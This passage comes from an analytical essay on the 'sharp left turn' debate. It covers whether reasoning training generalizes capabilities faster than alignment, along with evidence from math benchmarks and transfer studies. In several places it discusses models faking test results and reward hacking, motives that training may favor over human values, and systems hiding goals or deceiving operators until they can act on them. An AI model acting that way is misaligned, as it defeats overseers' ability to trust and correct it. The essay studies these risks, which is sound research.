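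This brings their position close to what Krakovna's group treated as the core of the hypothesis, which doesn't require generalization to be sudden and simultaneous. Gradual progress therefore does little to refute their position. Evidence against their main argument would have to show that developers can keep a system pursuing the goals they intend as its abilities grow.

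## The case that reasoning training is steady, checkable progress

Soares and Yudkowsky rely on one example of intelligence outpacing the process that shaped it, human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. The essay won first prize in a contest on views about AI held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

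### Why humans pulled ahead

An animal learns throughout its life, and almost everything it learns disappears when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes those very slowly. Human children also learn what earlier generations worked out. Pope estimates that a brain making two learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, the time evolution takes to make one. On this estimate, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture.

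On this account, human brains improved smoothly, with no sudden jump in generality. The improvement made little difference while each generation had to start from nothing. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Language models learn from the written record of human culture from the start. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution in effect trained billions of small ones and deleted them all. Each leading model also uses several times more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of earlier models' training would speed up progress only modestly.

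He also rejects the other half of the analogy, in which humans kept their appetites and never came to care about gene copies. Evolution influenced what people wanted only indirectly, through the drives that each brain started with and learned from. It did not correct people who learned to do something useless for reproduction, and it could not penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Gradient descent, the procedure that updates a model's parameters, acts directly on the network that does the thinking, and developers can stop it and change the training data at any point. A person born today is also a new brain that has learned from different experiences, rather than an ancient human in new surroundings. Pope therefore doesn't accept condoms as a case of a trained system's goals failing in unfamiliar conditions.

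He says a developer could repeat the human case only by building a learner whose own objective ignored human values, giving it about a billion times more optimization than the process that made it, and never supervising it. He compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers learn nothing when its cars explode.

### Whether evolution still counts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He asks readers to imagine a history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that anyone who saw that history would surely expect AI to develop more gently, so our actual history must be some evidence that it will develop less gently.

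Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's conditions are too strict. He argues that a learner inside a larger system could cause trouble even if nobody built it deliberately, and that it would only need to be better at the relevant tasks, not a billion times more powerful. As for the landmines, he argues that if that carmaker had dominated the market until recently, its success would be a good reason to worry about carmakers.

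The imagined history refutes the "no evidence" in Pope's title, but it does little to show how strong the evidence is. If culture explains the human leap, the leap is a weak reason to expect another when developers make a model larger or train it on more math problems.

The cultural explanation also has gaps. One reader pointed out that humans seem to have taken at least two sharp turns. The second, the rise of complex farming societies, came long after people had language and culture, so the start of cultural transmission can't explain it. Steven Byrnes adds in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that culture involves judging ideas and building on the good ones, as well as passing them on.

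### New methods and old safeguards

Pope thinks progress could still become rapid if AIs take over much of AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human transition, and thinks developers could study both with experiments on existing systems. Mowshowitz replies that an AI which improves AI training is doing much the same thing humans did when they learned to teach each other. He expects the whole transition to take years at most, which he considers a "sharp enough left turn".

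Reasoning training has something in common with an AI making its own training data, because the model learns from its own chains of thought. Pope, writing more than a year before o1, considered this kind of loop riskier than AIs doing AI research, because feedback could carry a system away from values people can live with. He still thought the risk manageable. He argued that training a model to do something in one situation mostly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and that an AI could not get far in a new field without data from that field. The limit on data is weaker in mathematics, where a checking program supplies new feedback without experiments. The principle about similar behaviour also applies to cheating, so a model that earns reward by faking one test result should become more likely to fake others.

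Pope is optimistic mainly because alignment techniques have usually survived changes in how developers build models. He lists eight such techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better rules for how much data to train on. He expects no technique to conflict badly with any advance. For example, RLHF developed on models built under the old data rules could work on models built under the new ones, with some adjustment. The main exception he makes is methods that read a model's internal structure, since a new architecture would require new tools. He urges researchers to test the claim by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring how much they interfere with each other.

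Reasoning training came after Pope's list, so it is a fair test. The early results mostly support him. OpenAI's o1-preview was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests, and preference-based rewards still worked on R1, apart from some reward hacking, which Pope would probably call an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz grants that such results are "not zero evidence", but says they are beside the point because the hypothesis is about much higher levels of capability.

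### Knowing what people want

AI researcher Beren Millidge expects alignment to generalize further than capabilities. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he starts from a remark in a paper on RLHF that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. He thinks this is because judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Small children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they can get it for themselves. Byrnes makes the same point about himself, saying that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but does have an opinion about making one.

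Millidge also points out that a reward model is often just a small component on top of a large language model, and that it works well without much effort. He takes this as a sign that pretraining has already taught the large model most of what it needs to know about human values, because people write about them constantly. Uncertainty also does less harm to a judge than to an agent, because a judge can assume that an unfamiliar outcome is bad and lose little, while an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will not achieve much.

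If this is right, reasoning training has a good starting point. R1-Zero began as a model pretrained on a vast amount of text about honesty, harm and permission. Such a model should be able to recognize that faking a test is not what the user wanted, even after it becomes good at faking tests. Lambert's lecture uses an old analogy in which learning from internet text is the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top.

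Lambert acknowledges that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the computing power used to train models that act as agents. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that companies already use more computing power for it than for pretraining, though according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) he based this on "what people say on Twitter". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that reinforcement learning merely draws out what a pretrained model can already do, because it succeeded before today's language models existed.

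Millidge acknowledges several open problems, including whose values to use and how exactly to make a system act on them. He also warns that a model trained directly against a less capable reward model may find the reward model's weak points, and he notes that current reward models are typically less capable than the models they train. Judging may be easier than acting, but this advantage shrinks when a strong system is searching for the judge's mistakes.

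A deeper objection is that a system may know what people want without wanting it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, develops Soares's point that failure corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A model might learn from a quirk in its training data that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. If this habit later produces a wrong answer that breaks some code, the model can trace the fault and stop trusting the habit. Flawed data might also teach a model to value niceness but enjoy making people depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and no failure like broken code will expose the problem.

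The essay also argues that reasoning training may favor the wrong motives. If trained on millions of calculus problems, a model with something like human empathy might spend some of its steps wondering whether this was the best use of its time. A model with stranger goals that suited single-minded work would score higher. The author expects the problem to grow as training tasks become longer and give the model more freedom, because developers will find it harder to guess which motives earn the most reward.

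None of this is experimental evidence, but it identifies a weakness in Millidge's argument. He gives good reasons to think a capable model will understand human preferences, but weaker ones to think it will act on them. His suggestion that an uncertain system should be cautious could partly address this, because a model that consulted people would let them correct its values. But the Goodfire essay points out that wanting to be corrected is itself a desire that training must first instill. So the disagreement is about whether a model's deference is strong enough to last when it gains new options.

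### Gains that follow the checks

Reasoning training should help most where a program can check the answer. Aidan McLaughlin argued this in his 2024 essay *The Problem With Reasoners*, written soon after o1 appeared. As a teenager, he admired AlphaZero, which had learned through reinforcement learning to play chess better than any human, and wondered how to train a similar program to write philosophy essays. If a teacher's grades were the reward, the program would never surpass the teacher, and real breakthroughs in philosophy are too rare to learn from. He concluded that reinforcement learning suits board games and protein folding, but not "open-ended thought without clear feedback", and that the new models were poor at the problems people should care about.

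Training depends on how easily someone or something can check the result. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains why it is inaccurate to describe the divide, as many people did, as one between questions with right answers and questions without them. Whether a reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must fit a list of constraints has no single right answer, yet a reader can quickly check whether it fits them.

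The range of checkable tasks has grown. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a comment on his blog that listed mathematics, logic and code as the original areas and added factual questions that take several searches to answer. That November, he quoted Andrej Karpathy's general rule that a neural network can learn any task it can practice. Practice requires being able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get a score for each. Karpathy holds that ability at other tasks has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to transfer.

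If Karpathy is right, abilities would grow mainly where developers had built something for models to practice on, so people could predict which abilities would come next. That would weaken claim 1 of the DeepMind breakdown, and claim 1a even more.

So far, 2026 has supported the rule and shown how much it covers. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, models are still "freakishly good at code and math" but get confused about whether to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, even though the car has to come too. In June, Karpathy wrote of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", in a passage Willison reposted. Many people care about software, so McLaughlin's verdict on the usefulness of reasoning models has held up poorly, though his narrower point about tasks without feedback has held up better. Gu, in *Thoughts on Scaling Taste*,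 argues that subjective skills will need a different kind of human supervision, because inventing checks for them and reusing the methods that worked for code is not enough.

Sutskever is more pessimistic about how well skills transfer. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reports that he compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at little else. He blames companies for designing training tasks with evaluations in mind. The car-wash mistake is the kind of gap he meant, but one anecdote can't show how large the gap is. Progress in programming doesn't count against his view, because companies train for it directly. Experiments on transfer to untrained subjects are a better test, and newer models than those he described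 could give a different result.

Even if models improve mainly where their answers can be checked, there are two reasons for concern. First, training on checkable subjects may also improve other abilities. The Goodfire essay argues that a model probably can't become very good at mathematics without becoming somewhat better at thinking in general. Second, programming, a checkable subject, is a large part of AI research, which Pope himself named as one route to rapid progress. The Redwood commenter expects that companies might concentrate on speeding up that research while other abilities lag behind.

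The other reason is that no program can check alignment. Karpathy's rule therefore implies that reasoning training improves competence directly, while good motives must come from imitation or transfer. The same pattern that weakens claim 1 gives some support to claim 2.

### Small steps

One argument for continuity is that AI research itself advances gradually. In an online discussion of how many breakthroughs separate current AI from superintelligence, one participant called reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known advance of the previous year and a half, and said that even they had arrived very continuously. OpenAI had some form of prototype by November 2023, ten months before it announced o1. Researchers usually test weak versions of new ideas at small scale and then improve them. Even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, built on self-attention, a mechanism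 that several earlier papers had introduced.

Pope had made a related point about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that it could reliably predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Such predictions give a developer some warning of what a larger model will be able to do.

The participant put about 10% on a breakthrough that takes AI from well below very powerful to very powerful within about a month, and about 40% on very powerful AI arriving while a method less than a year old is substantially speeding up progress. The second would leave people some time to react, but perhaps not much. Progress can also look smoother inside a company than outside it. The public did not see those ten months of development, only the jump in exam scores when OpenAI announced o1.

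Optimists care about continuity mainly because it makes tests more informative. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can fix the problems they find in one model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's unreadable reasoning, and expect most of the lessons to apply to the next.

Mowshowitz objects that the plan to learn from current systems "assumes the conclusion", because it takes for granted that what holds before they become dangerously general will hold afterward. Pope could answer that a hypothesis that discounts every test on existing systems leaves no way to find out that it is wrong. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the tests any better. On Soares's account, a system starts to deceive its operators when deception would help it, and a small gain in ability could make deception worthwhile. Small steps give people much less protection against a motive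 that stays hidden until the system can act on it than against problems that grow gradually.

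## The case that the turn has not begun, and how the three views can be tested

Pope and Mowshowitz disagree about how much tests on today's models reveal about far more capable ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks such tests can't settle the matter, because the turn is a change in how a system learns and that change hasn't started. He set out this position in his 2025 review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

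### Learning without an answer key

Byrnes begins with a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero also kept improving the longer its developers ran it, because it contained a simulator that could detect checkmate and so determine who had won. Lean, a programming language for proofs, plays the same role in mathematics because its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. An AI can write many candidate proofs and train on those that Lean accepts, as in RLVR.

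The mathematicians in the building have no such checker, and people built modern mathematics without one. Byrnes attributes this to discernment, a person's sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. His example is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy next to his colleagues but had such good judgement about concepts that he rebuilt large parts of modern mathematics. Discernment works in any subject, including economics, law and military strategy, where no program can check the answer. It also improves with practice, even when nobody can be certain which judgements were right.

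On this account, open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, so that each round of work builds on what the last round kept. Natural selection does this with genes, and science does it with theories. A system that can do all three can go arbitrarily far beyond the knowledge it started with.

Byrnes thinks Pope's cultural explanation of the human leap covers only how ideas arise and spread. Language models take in ideas on a huge scale, but they don't yet pick out the good ones and build on them without help. They are still very useful when a person does the sorting, but without that, nonsense piles up. Byrnes's example is the misleading AI-generated pictures that flooded image searches.

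Pope did discuss selection elsewhere. He wrote that a system can teach itself a subject if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones, because it can then train on the good ones. Byrnes agrees, but says Pope overlooks how far the system's ability to judge its outputs can also improve without outside feedback.

Pope and Byrnes also differ over data. Pope thought an AI might progress rapidly by seeking out new data, for example by running a very fast cycle of biology experiments. Byrnes objects to treating experiments as the limit on progress. He calls them the fuel and discernment "the engine and steering wheel", because a researcher needs a good hunch to know which experiment is worth running. In every field, some researchers have produced far more lasting results than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own neuroscience work, the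 data he needs is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed well. If Pope is right, outsiders could estimate how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs. That count would show very little if Byrnes is right, because an AI could pull ahead by rereading old papers.

Byrnes raises an objection to his own account. People seem to have made the least progress in subjects that lack a checker, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, so perhaps discernment isn't worth much. He finds some truth in this but thinks it overstated. One of his readers supported it with the example of religion, where the best predictor of a person's belief is the religion they were born into. Mathematics before proof assistants is still a good counterexample to the objection, though a somewhat special one, because mathematicians agree unusually well on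 what makes a step valid and could check each other's work by hand.

### What would change at the turn

Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the transition from AI that can't learn in this open-ended way to AI that can. He claimed that the models publicly available in early 2025 did not learn this way to any significant degree.

Byrnes accepts that these models have some discernment. In its chains of thought, o1 often notices that an idea doesn't fit an error message. But the models lack a way to keep the result. A person who realizes that a belief is false drops it for good, and a healthy scientific field removes it from the next textbook. A language model keeps the correction only while it is working on the same text, unless its developers later train on it. RLVR does change the model permanently, but he considers it anchored to existing human knowledge because it relies on problems whose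 answers people can already recognize.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor match for AI training, and he bases his expectation that alignment will suffer on a different analogy. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built human beings 100,000 years ago to spread their genes, tested them in the Africa of the time, and left. When she returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she designed and exploring video games instead of the countryside. People have since invented options that she never tested them against. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that keeps learning, and he expects it to continue because each discovery brings new options.

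AI developers can watch their systems, whereas Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes concedes that this "really changes the mental image", but he doubts the supervision will last, because an AI that needs a person to approve every idea is much less useful than one that doesn't. He thinks good motives might survive open-ended learning even without that supervision, at least in a system that works only on technical problems, but he doesn't think this would happen by default.

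He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run. He guesses that it might last a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. He is estimating how long the transition would take once it began, and he gives no date for its start.

### The argument from gradual scaling

A commenter on the review thought Byrnes had left out a good reason for optimism. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, had estimated that the computing power needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the accuracy developers want, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much computing power. The commenter concluded that abilities would rise slowly enough for safety methods to carry over from each model to the next, except in the case of AI that improves itself without people involved.

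Byrnes answered that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains, and without anyone outside the species training them better. Language models, he argued, had improved over the previous six months only because people gave them more layers, new data and new training methods. He put automated AI research in the same category, comparing it to early humans breeding cleverer children. He distinguished open-ended learning from all of these, and wrote that the transition to it "hasn't even started".

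Byrnes was unsure whether the turn would start with a large algorithmic advance or a smaller change to the training setup, like the one that produced o1. He did not see how simply scaling up the methods of the time could cause it. So although he doesn't count reasoning training as the turn, he can treat it as a model of how the turn could arrive, through one company's new training method.

The commenter also found the prospect of open-ended learning frightening, and the two disagreed less by the end than they had at the start. The commenter still thought that a turn was unlikely to appear without warning if progress was continuous. That depends on what people measure, because steady progress on exams gives no warning about an ability that the exams don't test. In 2025, Byrnes had not proposed a practical test for the ability he cared about.

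### Byrnes in 2026

By 2026, AI agents could work on software for hours at a time. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes told the podcast host Liron that he supposed this went further than he had expected. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would plateau, reasoning that chess engines keep getting better at chess without becoming good at anything else.

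Byrnes kept the underlying claim and illustrated it with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. Humans were once in a similar position on Earth, and they invented language, science and the modern economy. Byrnes doesn't think the models would build new knowledge on top of new knowledge in the same way.

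He holds this view partly because he sees reasoning training as a thin layer on top of imitation. He cites a paper which found that when a trained reasoning model solves a problem on the first try, the model it started from usually solves it at least once in a thousand tries. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. He credits pretraining with hundreds or thousands of bits, since a model with random parameters would essentially never write a correct answer. He warned that papers from outside the leading companies may lag behind what those companies do, and the estimate could be quite different for a model with far more reinforcement learning.

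Byrnes's March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* discusses an experiment that people could run. Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read and ask it questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts the model would fail. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, so a student has to master matrices before eigenvectors make sense. A human student's brain changes as she works through the book. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the whole subject again for every token it writes, within a limited number of processing steps.

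One critic replied that the chain of thought removes this limit. A model could write an explanation of matrices that suits it, then read it later and build on it, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write better notes. Nobody has tested this experimentally. The critic admitted that the process might be messy and extremely inefficient, but noted that people's progress in linear algebra was inefficient too. The critic also thought that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, because much of the necessary theory is already in the training data.

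Some people at AI companies expect the obstacle to be overcome soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, may be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If they are right, Byrnes's view implies that the turn would begin around then, and he would expect it to make the models less friendly. People have written nothing about a field that doesn't exist yet, so a model that invents one has no examples to imitate and needs some other rule for choosing which changes to its parameters to keep. He thinks that if the rule is to keep whatever gets results, each round of changes will weaken the good habits that came from imitating people.

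### Research mathematics as a test

In his review, Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might have changed in the past few hours. The claim now looks out of date, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, and it supplied Lean proofs. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained, Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at the time.

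It was also hard to tell how often such attempts succeed. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company hadn't disclosed how many there were or how much people had helped the model.

A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI provides some of the missing numbers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for those that seemed most interesting and difficult. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Only a machine-checked proof or disproof counted.

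A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought Astra's total to five. These attempts cost over $220,000. No solution cost more than $1,384, so nearly all the money went on failures. Astra failed between two and five times on most of the problems it didn't solve.

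In October, OpenAI released over 700 proofs under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalized could contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by October 29, many of them through that release. Epoch's own five results have the strongest guarantee because Epoch fixed the formal statements beforehand and its checker accepted only proofs of exactly those statements from permitted axioms.

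Astra needed something like discernment to get these results, in addition to search with a perfect checker, which Byrnes always allowed for. In Epoch's setup, Astra could run Lean while it worked and find out at any time whether a step was valid, but Lean doesn't indicate which steps are worth trying. Astra had about 16 hours to choose well among an enormous number of possible approaches.

An earlier result is harder to explain as search with a checker. An OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Others formalized the proof in Lean only afterwards, so the model had produced a correct argument before any program confirmed it. The formalization took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because they had to derive a deep theorem that the original proof could cite.

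In all these cases, people still decided what was worth asking. Erdős posed the problems, and Bloom judged which of them would earn a place in a high-level journal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking a model the right question. Two other models later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a commentator he quotes, but by then everyone knew which question to ask.

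The benchmark also did not test whether results accumulate. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but Epoch ran these as repeat trials to see how much the outcome varied, so no attempt was meant to build on an earlier one. The proofs may eventually end up in later models' training data, but only if developers put them there.

Byrnes wrote in March that language models had not produced new conceptual frameworks in mathematics, and said mathematicians seemed to agree. Astra came later, and Epoch was still waiting for mathematicians to digest its solutions when it published the results. A concept that Astra invented and mathematicians then adopted would be stronger evidence against Byrnes's claim than many more solved problems from a list. So far, the results show that models can go beyond what people have proved, but they don't show a system that chooses its own questions and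 keeps what it learns.

### Can evidence count against the hypothesis?

If safety tests on current models don't count because the turn hasn't started, the hypothesis can look impossible to refute. Soares raised this objection to his own view in 2022, asking whether he would keep believing that alignment is hard while evidence accumulated that it was easy.

He answered that he was listing in advance some findings he would not treat as evidence, so that nobody could later cite them and ask him to change his mind. His main example was skill at answering moral questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee any more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understands what hunger is for. He expected models to score increasingly well on alignment measures before the turn, and people to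 be falsely reassured.

A critic can reply that this makes the hypothesis unfalsifiable, because Soares predicts good behaviour before the turn and bad behaviour would support him too. Soares partly accepts this. He says his view has the inconvenient property that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks people have already seen most of the advance warning they will get.

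He names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of how intelligence works. Another is seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognize them when they came. Full superintelligence without a turn would also convince him, though too late to be useful.

Soares's reason for discounting moral questions is sound, but his thresholds are weaker. Since 2022, models have learned to reason at length and have solved open problems in mathematics, and a critic could reasonably count either as a threshold passed without a turn. Without a list of thresholds written beforehand, nobody can say whether Soares should have changed his mind.

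Byrnes's version has the same problem with alignment. He told the commenter that arguments about an AI's motives after the turn are untested, and that observing models from before the turn can't settle them. But developers could test his claim about capabilities now by running the linear algebra experiment. If a model passed, Byrnes would be wrong about the limits of language models, and researchers could check whether its behaviour had changed along with its abilities.

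People who expect steady progress and people who think the turn has not begun make most of the same predictions about current models, and disagree mainly about what comes later. Evidence from current models is therefore most useful for testing the claim that reasoning training already leads toward the turn. In the table, an equals sign marks a prediction that at least two of the views share, so evidence for it can't distinguish between those views.

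| Question | Reasoning training leads toward the turn | Progress is steady and checkable | The turn has not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do gains spread to untrained subjects? | Yes. General skill and persistence appear in subjects nobody trained for. | = Only weakly. Gains are largest where a program can check the answer. | = Only weakly. Gains are largest where a checker or plenty of human text exists. |
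| What shape is the trend? | = Smooth so far. Systems may pull away once they cross a threshold. | = Smooth so far. It stays smooth enough to predict. | = Smooth so far. It bends when open-ended learning begins. |
| Does alignment carry over? | = Scores on alignment tests improve. Cheating and concealment grow as outcome-based training increases. | = Scores on alignment tests improve. Existing methods keep working with ordinary repairs. | = Scores on alignment tests improve. Existing methods may fail once open-ended learning begins. |
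| Is there time to respond? | Little. Competition hurries developers, and they train away the warning signs. | = Enough for now. Each model is close to the last, so most fixes still apply. | = Enough for now. The transition may last a couple of years, and people will probably waste them. |

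## Do the gains spread to subjects the model was not trained on?

Claim 1 of the DeepMind breakdown is about domains nobody optimized the system for. To test this claim on reasoning models, researchers have to know which subjects a model was trained on during reinforcement learning, and then evaluate the model on others. The companies behind the strongest models rarely publish that information, so controlled studies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Most of these are far smaller than the leading systems.

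### Trained models against their starting points

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had disclosed what they used for reinforcement learning. It tested each model and the model it had started from on the same 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Four benchmarks covered mathematics, seven covered programming, and five covered what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which included medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

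On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge benchmarks.

A few extreme cases drive these averages. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training domains, and without them the average change there would be a gain of about 1.3 points. One of the three, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on the fact-checking benchmark. It could probably still check facts but no longer gave its answers in a form that the grading program could read. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on a set of easy programming problems rose from 0.5% to 76.8%, though it could surely write some short programs beforehand. The comparison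 therefore partly measures how models present their answers, which makes both the gains and the losses look larger than the underlying changes in ability.

### Training on a single subject

The 18 models also differed in their training data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu's group ran its own experiment. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. The group trained one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge questions, using 40,000 problems for each copy and GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm.

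The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 points on everything else combined. None of the three copies improved significantly overall outside its own domain, although training on mathematics helped with programming and training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics. The knowledge copy did worse on knowledge questions than before training.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the kind of reasoning each subject needs. They had a language model label every step in solutions to 1,470 benchmark questions, for example as planning, calculating or checking. Solutions in mathematics and programming contained a similar mixture of steps. Programming and knowledge questions differed most, nearly four times as much as mathematics and programming did on their measure. A legal question may require reading a long document and weighing conflicting evidence, which has little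 in common with working through a proof.

The scores on individual benchmarks complicate this explanation. Most of the mathematics copy's loss on knowledge questions came from finance, where its score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its scores in law and fact-checking barely moved, and of its two medical scores, one rose and the other fell. The finance score also fell in the copy that practiced programming and in the copy that practiced knowledge questions, so the subject of the training data can't be the whole reason.

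Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning for one copy and supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model for the others.

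After only 140 training steps on mathematics, the copy trained with reinforcement learning had improved from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming. It also improved slightly on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format. The copy trained to imitate long chains of thought did almost as well in mathematics and science, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

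Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method disturbs the original model. They asked both copies to write a resignation email, then counted the tokens in each answer that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 in the reinforcement learning copy's email and 158 in the supervised copy's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong to a mathematical chain of thought and have no use in an email. This explanation is plausible, since reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model already writes and leaves most other behaviour alone. Imitation brings in another model's habits, which then appear in tasks where they do harm.

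### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the models' different starting points. Hu's small model could already reason before the experiment, while Huan's had never been trained to answer questions. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Hu and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned | Huan and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter pretrained model |
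|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 27.9% → 31.9% | 13.0% → 55.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 17.5% → 20.3% | 29.7% → 40.6% |
| Medical exam questions (a different set in each study) | 26.1% → 23.3% | 37.6% → 40.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | not tested | 42.6% → 57.7% |
| Finance | 52.0% → 44.7% | not tested |

The AIME score rose by 43 points in Huan's experiment and by 4 in Hu's. Huan's experiment therefore shows what a raw model gains when it first learns to reason, while Hu's shows what further practice adds to a model that could already reason. Both results can be right if most of the transfer happens when a model first learns to reason.

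One of Hu's additional runs supports this. The group repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't learned from R1, and this time the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. Claim 1 depends on whether the other scores rise at all, and here they did on average, though unevenly. The score on one medical benchmark rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while the score on easy programming problems fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Hu and colleagues count the run as further evidence of weak transfer because the gap between mathematics and everything else was again about 5 points.

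Huan and colleagues also measured transfer in a way that overstates it. Their index takes the average gain on other subjects, relative to the starting scores, and divides it by the same figure for mathematics. The reinforcement learning copy's index was about 80% on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, but it would be about 15% without one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The questions on that benchmark were multiple choice, so a starting score of 10.7% suggests that the raw model often failed to give a readable answer. The supervised copies, which transferred badly elsewhere, scored slightly higher on this benchmark than the reinforcement learning copy.

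The choice of subjects also matters. Huan's other reasoning tasks covered science, programming, planning and a medical exam, but not law or finance. The medical exam was the closest of the four to Hu's knowledge questions, and the gain there was only 2.6 points. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that mathematics practice improves programming but does not clearly help with professional knowledge.

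Small effects in either study also need caution, because evaluation choices alone can produce differences as large. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-ran published models under standard conditions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their 2024 AIME score for one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is also among Hu's 18, differed from the published score by almost 8 points.

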